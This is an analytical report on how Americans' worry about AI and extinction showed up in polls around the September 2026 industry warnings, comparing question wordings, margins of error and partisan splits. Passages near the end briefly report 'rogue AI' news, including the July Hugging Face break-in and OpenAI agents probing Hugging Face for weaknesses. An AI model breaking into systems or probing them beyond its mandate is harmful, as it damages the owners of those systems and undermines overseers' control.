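The American public heard both kinds of warning in September 2026. OpenAI gave its March 2028 date on 6 September, and Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown followed on 12 September. Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story.

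Several pollsters surveyed Americans before the end of September 2026. Together, their surveys resemble a large before-and-after study, but unlike the Harvard study, they lack matching results from before the warnings for some of their most alarming findings. Those findings show how worried people were, but not whether they had become more worried.

### How worried Americans were that month

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% called it moderate. The total of 63% depends heavily on the last group. Someone who thinks disaster has a one-in-twenty chance might well call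 the risk moderate, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans expect it to happen.

In a national Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of them may not have been thinking about loss of control. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival but didn't pick autonomous AI as the bigger worry. This fits the message contest, where messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk.

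CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Most people also wanted AI to develop more slowly, though the share who wanted it to stop depended on the options each poll offered. Politico's poll asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown.

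The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

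### Questions that pollsters repeated

Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm. The figure was 55% in March 2026, when Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone, and 53% in September, after the warnings.

The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September survey had a similar margin, the true change lies between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three. The warnings could have made opinion of AI slightly worse, but they probably didn't cause anything close to the previous year's 11-point rise, unless something else was improving people's view of AI at the same time.

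Much of that earlier rise came from people making up their minds. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned that it would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Whatever caused these changes happened well before September.

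A question about daily life is a poor measure of fear about extinction, though. Someone could decide that AI might kill everyone in ten years and still expect it to be useful until then. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported no question on human survival in March, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 73% who were concerned about it in September. The 80% who said in March that they were concerned about AI in general were answering a different question, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that people had calmed down.

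The polling firm YouGov has been asking about extinction itself for longer. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults it polled were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in a poll of 1,099 people between 31 March and 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

Concern about extinction from AI was almost exactly the same after three years as at the start, with no sign of a steady rise. In that time AI improved enormously, and the heads of the leading companies said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The dip in early 2025 may be partly chance, since two samples of about 1,100 people can easily differ by five points.

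Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar pattern with a milder question. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It then stayed between 50% and 52%, and was 52% in June 2026. The rise came as ChatGPT spread and as talk of extinction first reached a wide audience, so either could have caused it.

Support for regulation was already high before the warnings. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The two questions are too different to show whether support rose, and it had little room to rise.

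### People who name AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The question doesn't mention AI, because mentioning it would suggest the connection to respondents. The Observatory counts a person as aware of the risk if the list includes AI or something close to it, such as robots or computers. "Technology" is too vague to count.

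The share of people who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026. The last figure dates from August at the latest, so the whole increase came before the September warnings.

With about 300 people in each survey, the standard error of the last change is √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 7 points. The same calculation gives these results for each interval.

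| Period | Rise (percentage points) | Margin of error | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 5 | ±4.7 | 1.3 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | ±5.5 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 9 | ±6.3 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 to summer 2026 | 10 | ±7.2 | about 1.3 |

The last rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could be from about 3 to 17 points. The Observatory suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as it did after the launch of ChatGPT. The table is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because the last two monthly rates differ by about 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1.

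These calculations treat the participants as a random sample, but they were recruited through Prolific. Prolific's participants lean liberal, which matters more than it used to because liberals have become much more worried about AI than conservatives have. A panel with too many liberals would exaggerate the national increase. The Observatory says that the 34% doesn't mean much on its own, and that some participants don't take its questions seriously.

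Even so, more people were naming AI while YouGov's figure for concern hardly changed. Perhaps people who would always have said yes to a question about AI and extinction now think of the danger without being prompted. The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and that summer's news about rogue AI caused the latest rise. The July break-in at Hugging Face was the best-known case.

If awareness kept rising at the recent rate, it would reach about 39% by December 2026 even without the executives' September warnings. A survey of 300 people would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The Observatory would therefore need a much larger sample to tell whether the warnings had added a few points to the trend.

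### When different questions look like a change of opinion

Comparing polls that asked different questions can make fear appear to surge. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Here is that result with four others, in date order.

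| Date in 2026 | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March to 2 April | They were concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% | YouGov |
| 29 May to 3 June | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
| Summer | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (unprompted) | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| 13 to 15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
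| Published 30 September | They were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The percentages have more than doubled since the summer, but the questions also became easier to agree with, so fear may not have risen as much. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance would probably say no to The Argument's question and yes to Quinnipiac's without having changed their mind.

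The answer options also affect the gap between the polls. YouGov lets people say they aren't sure, and 18% did. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents, who spoke to an interviewer, gave no usable answer. Counting only people who gave an opinion would shrink the gap from 28 points to about 20. The wording probably explains much of the rest, because Quinnipiac asked about something AI "could potentially" do and YouGov asked about something it "will" do.

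The same problem may explain why sources disagree about trends in concern over loss of control. One 2026 post reports that this concern fell from 67% to 36%, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%. A real fall of 31 points would be far larger than any change in the repeated questions above, where most results rose or stayed flat.

Wording alone can produce a gap that large. In YouGov's spring survey, 80% of people were concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race. A writer could reasonably describe either figure as concern about loss of control. The two figures are 35 points apart, and a change of opinion over time can't explain the difference because they come from the same survey. A drop from 67% to 36% is not good evidence that people have stopped worrying unless a pollster asked similar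 samples the same question both times.

The 80% is also close to the figures for concrete harms in the same survey, where 76% were concerned about AI replacing human jobs and 81% about deepfakes, which are fake videos and recordings made with AI. A mild version of loss of control concerned roughly as many people as the harms that campaigners consider most persuasive. Many respondents may have been picturing a computer that turns down a loan application rather than one that resists its developers, but campaigners could start from the loan example.

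### A political divide

National averages hide that concern about AI has risen among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their change alone would add nearly five points to the national figure. The rise could have happened at any time in those three years, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the September warnings.

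Democrats and Republicans differed in much the same way after the warnings. In a survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

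This divide predates the executives' September warnings. In March, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The warnings may have widened the gap. Republicans who follow Trump's lead had a reason to discount the executives, and conservatives in Engagious' July focus groups had already found them unconvincing.

But many of Trump's supporters disagreed with him. In Politico's poll, 44% of his 2024 voters wanted a pause in AI development, compared with 58% of Kamala Harris's. And 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Harris's said there was at least a moderate risk of destruction.

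The parties were closer still on what the government should do. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, thought it should give high priority to each of two goals, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The parties differed more over the environment and over competition with countries such as China. The agreement on human control gives campaigners some reason to emphasise it, particularly if Battiston and colleagues are right that turning AI into a party issue makes it harder to mobilise people.

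### Concern that people don't act on

Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A low share is understandable, since prices and health care affect people every day. Surprisingly, though, the answer seemed to depend little on whether voters expected AI to end humanity.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of other voters. Both percentages are approximate because of rounding, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

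One explanation is that people who answer "likely" are expressing a general unease about AI rather than making a forecast. Another is that the danger seems too remote, which is roughly the view of Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data. People may also see nothing useful to do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Witte's model predicts that people who feel this way will avoid the subject.

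The AP-NORC result doesn't contradict The Argument's. Eight in ten people said that human control of AI should be an important priority, but they were rating one goal of AI policy, not ranking it above inflation or immigration. About half also gave high priority to technological innovation, a goal that could easily conflict with tighter control.

The Argument's poll came three months before the warnings, so AI may have risen in voters' priorities since then. Jain thinks such changes can be sudden. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. If they are right, the low priority voters give AI today is weak evidence of how they would react to a serious accident.

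The 2026 midterm elections are a poor test of whether concern about AI affects behaviour, because people who cared intensely about AI had no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, so neither party would have gained much even if AI had been every voter's top issue.

Fortune notes that data centres featured in major races, but opposition to a data centre isn't necessarily opposition to advanced AI. In March Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed having one in their own community by 65% to 24%. Of the three reasons it offered opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Loss of control wasn't on the list, so we don't know how many would have chosen it. The high figures for electricity and water suggest that a candidate could campaign successfully against data centres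 without mentioning extinction.

Petitions and protests would be better evidence if their demands were specific. The Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll included a photograph of people, described in the caption as "a small group", calling for restrictions outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. In Britain, the September letter from MPs and peers came after well over a year of lobbying by ControlAI, so it isn't clear evidence of a response to the executives.

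Another possible measure is web searches, which Trippenbach and colleagues used to track interest in AI regulation. A brief peak in September 2026 would show only that people had read the news. It would be more useful to check whether searches for ways to act, such as how to contact a representative about AI, stayed high for several months.

### Warnings, incidents and better AI

Even if every pollster had asked identical questions in August and October, and fear of extinction had risen by ten points, the executives' warnings would be only one possible cause. The Hugging Face break-in was two months old, and new details were still emerging. On the day it reported Politico's results, The Express Tribune also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. That story might have worried respondents who had heard nothing about Amodei.

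AI was also improving. Some people will have become more worried after seeing a new model do part of their job, while its usefulness may have reassured others. These causes overlap. Executives cite incidents when they give warnings, journalists pay more attention to incidents after a warning, and more capable models make both more believable. A pollster can't separate the causes by asking people why they are worried, because people often don't know what changed their minds.

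Comparing people who had heard the warnings with people who hadn't would not solve the problem. People who follow the news about AI already differ from people who don't, much as the audience at the Harvard talk differed from other Americans. Another country would not work as a control group either, because the warnings crossed borders. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* mentions that week's warnings when introducing its findings.

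A survey already under way when a warning appears can give better evidence of its effect. If interviewers reach people in a fairly random order, those who answered the day before can serve as a control group for those who answered the day after, since few other things change in two days. Public First's survey began a day too late for Amodei's essay, and AP-NORC's began nearly two weeks after it. A firm that polls every day could still look for a jump in its results around 12 September, although this would capture only the immediate effect.

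Surveys that began before the warnings would help measure longer-term effects if they were repeated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March and about as many in June and July, asking, among other things, what they expected AI to do to the United States over the next ten years. A third survey in the series would show whether opinion had changed faster since the summer than it had between the first two surveys. If it had, the executives' warnings would be one possible cause among several, and researchers would need an experiment to find out how much the warnings contributed.
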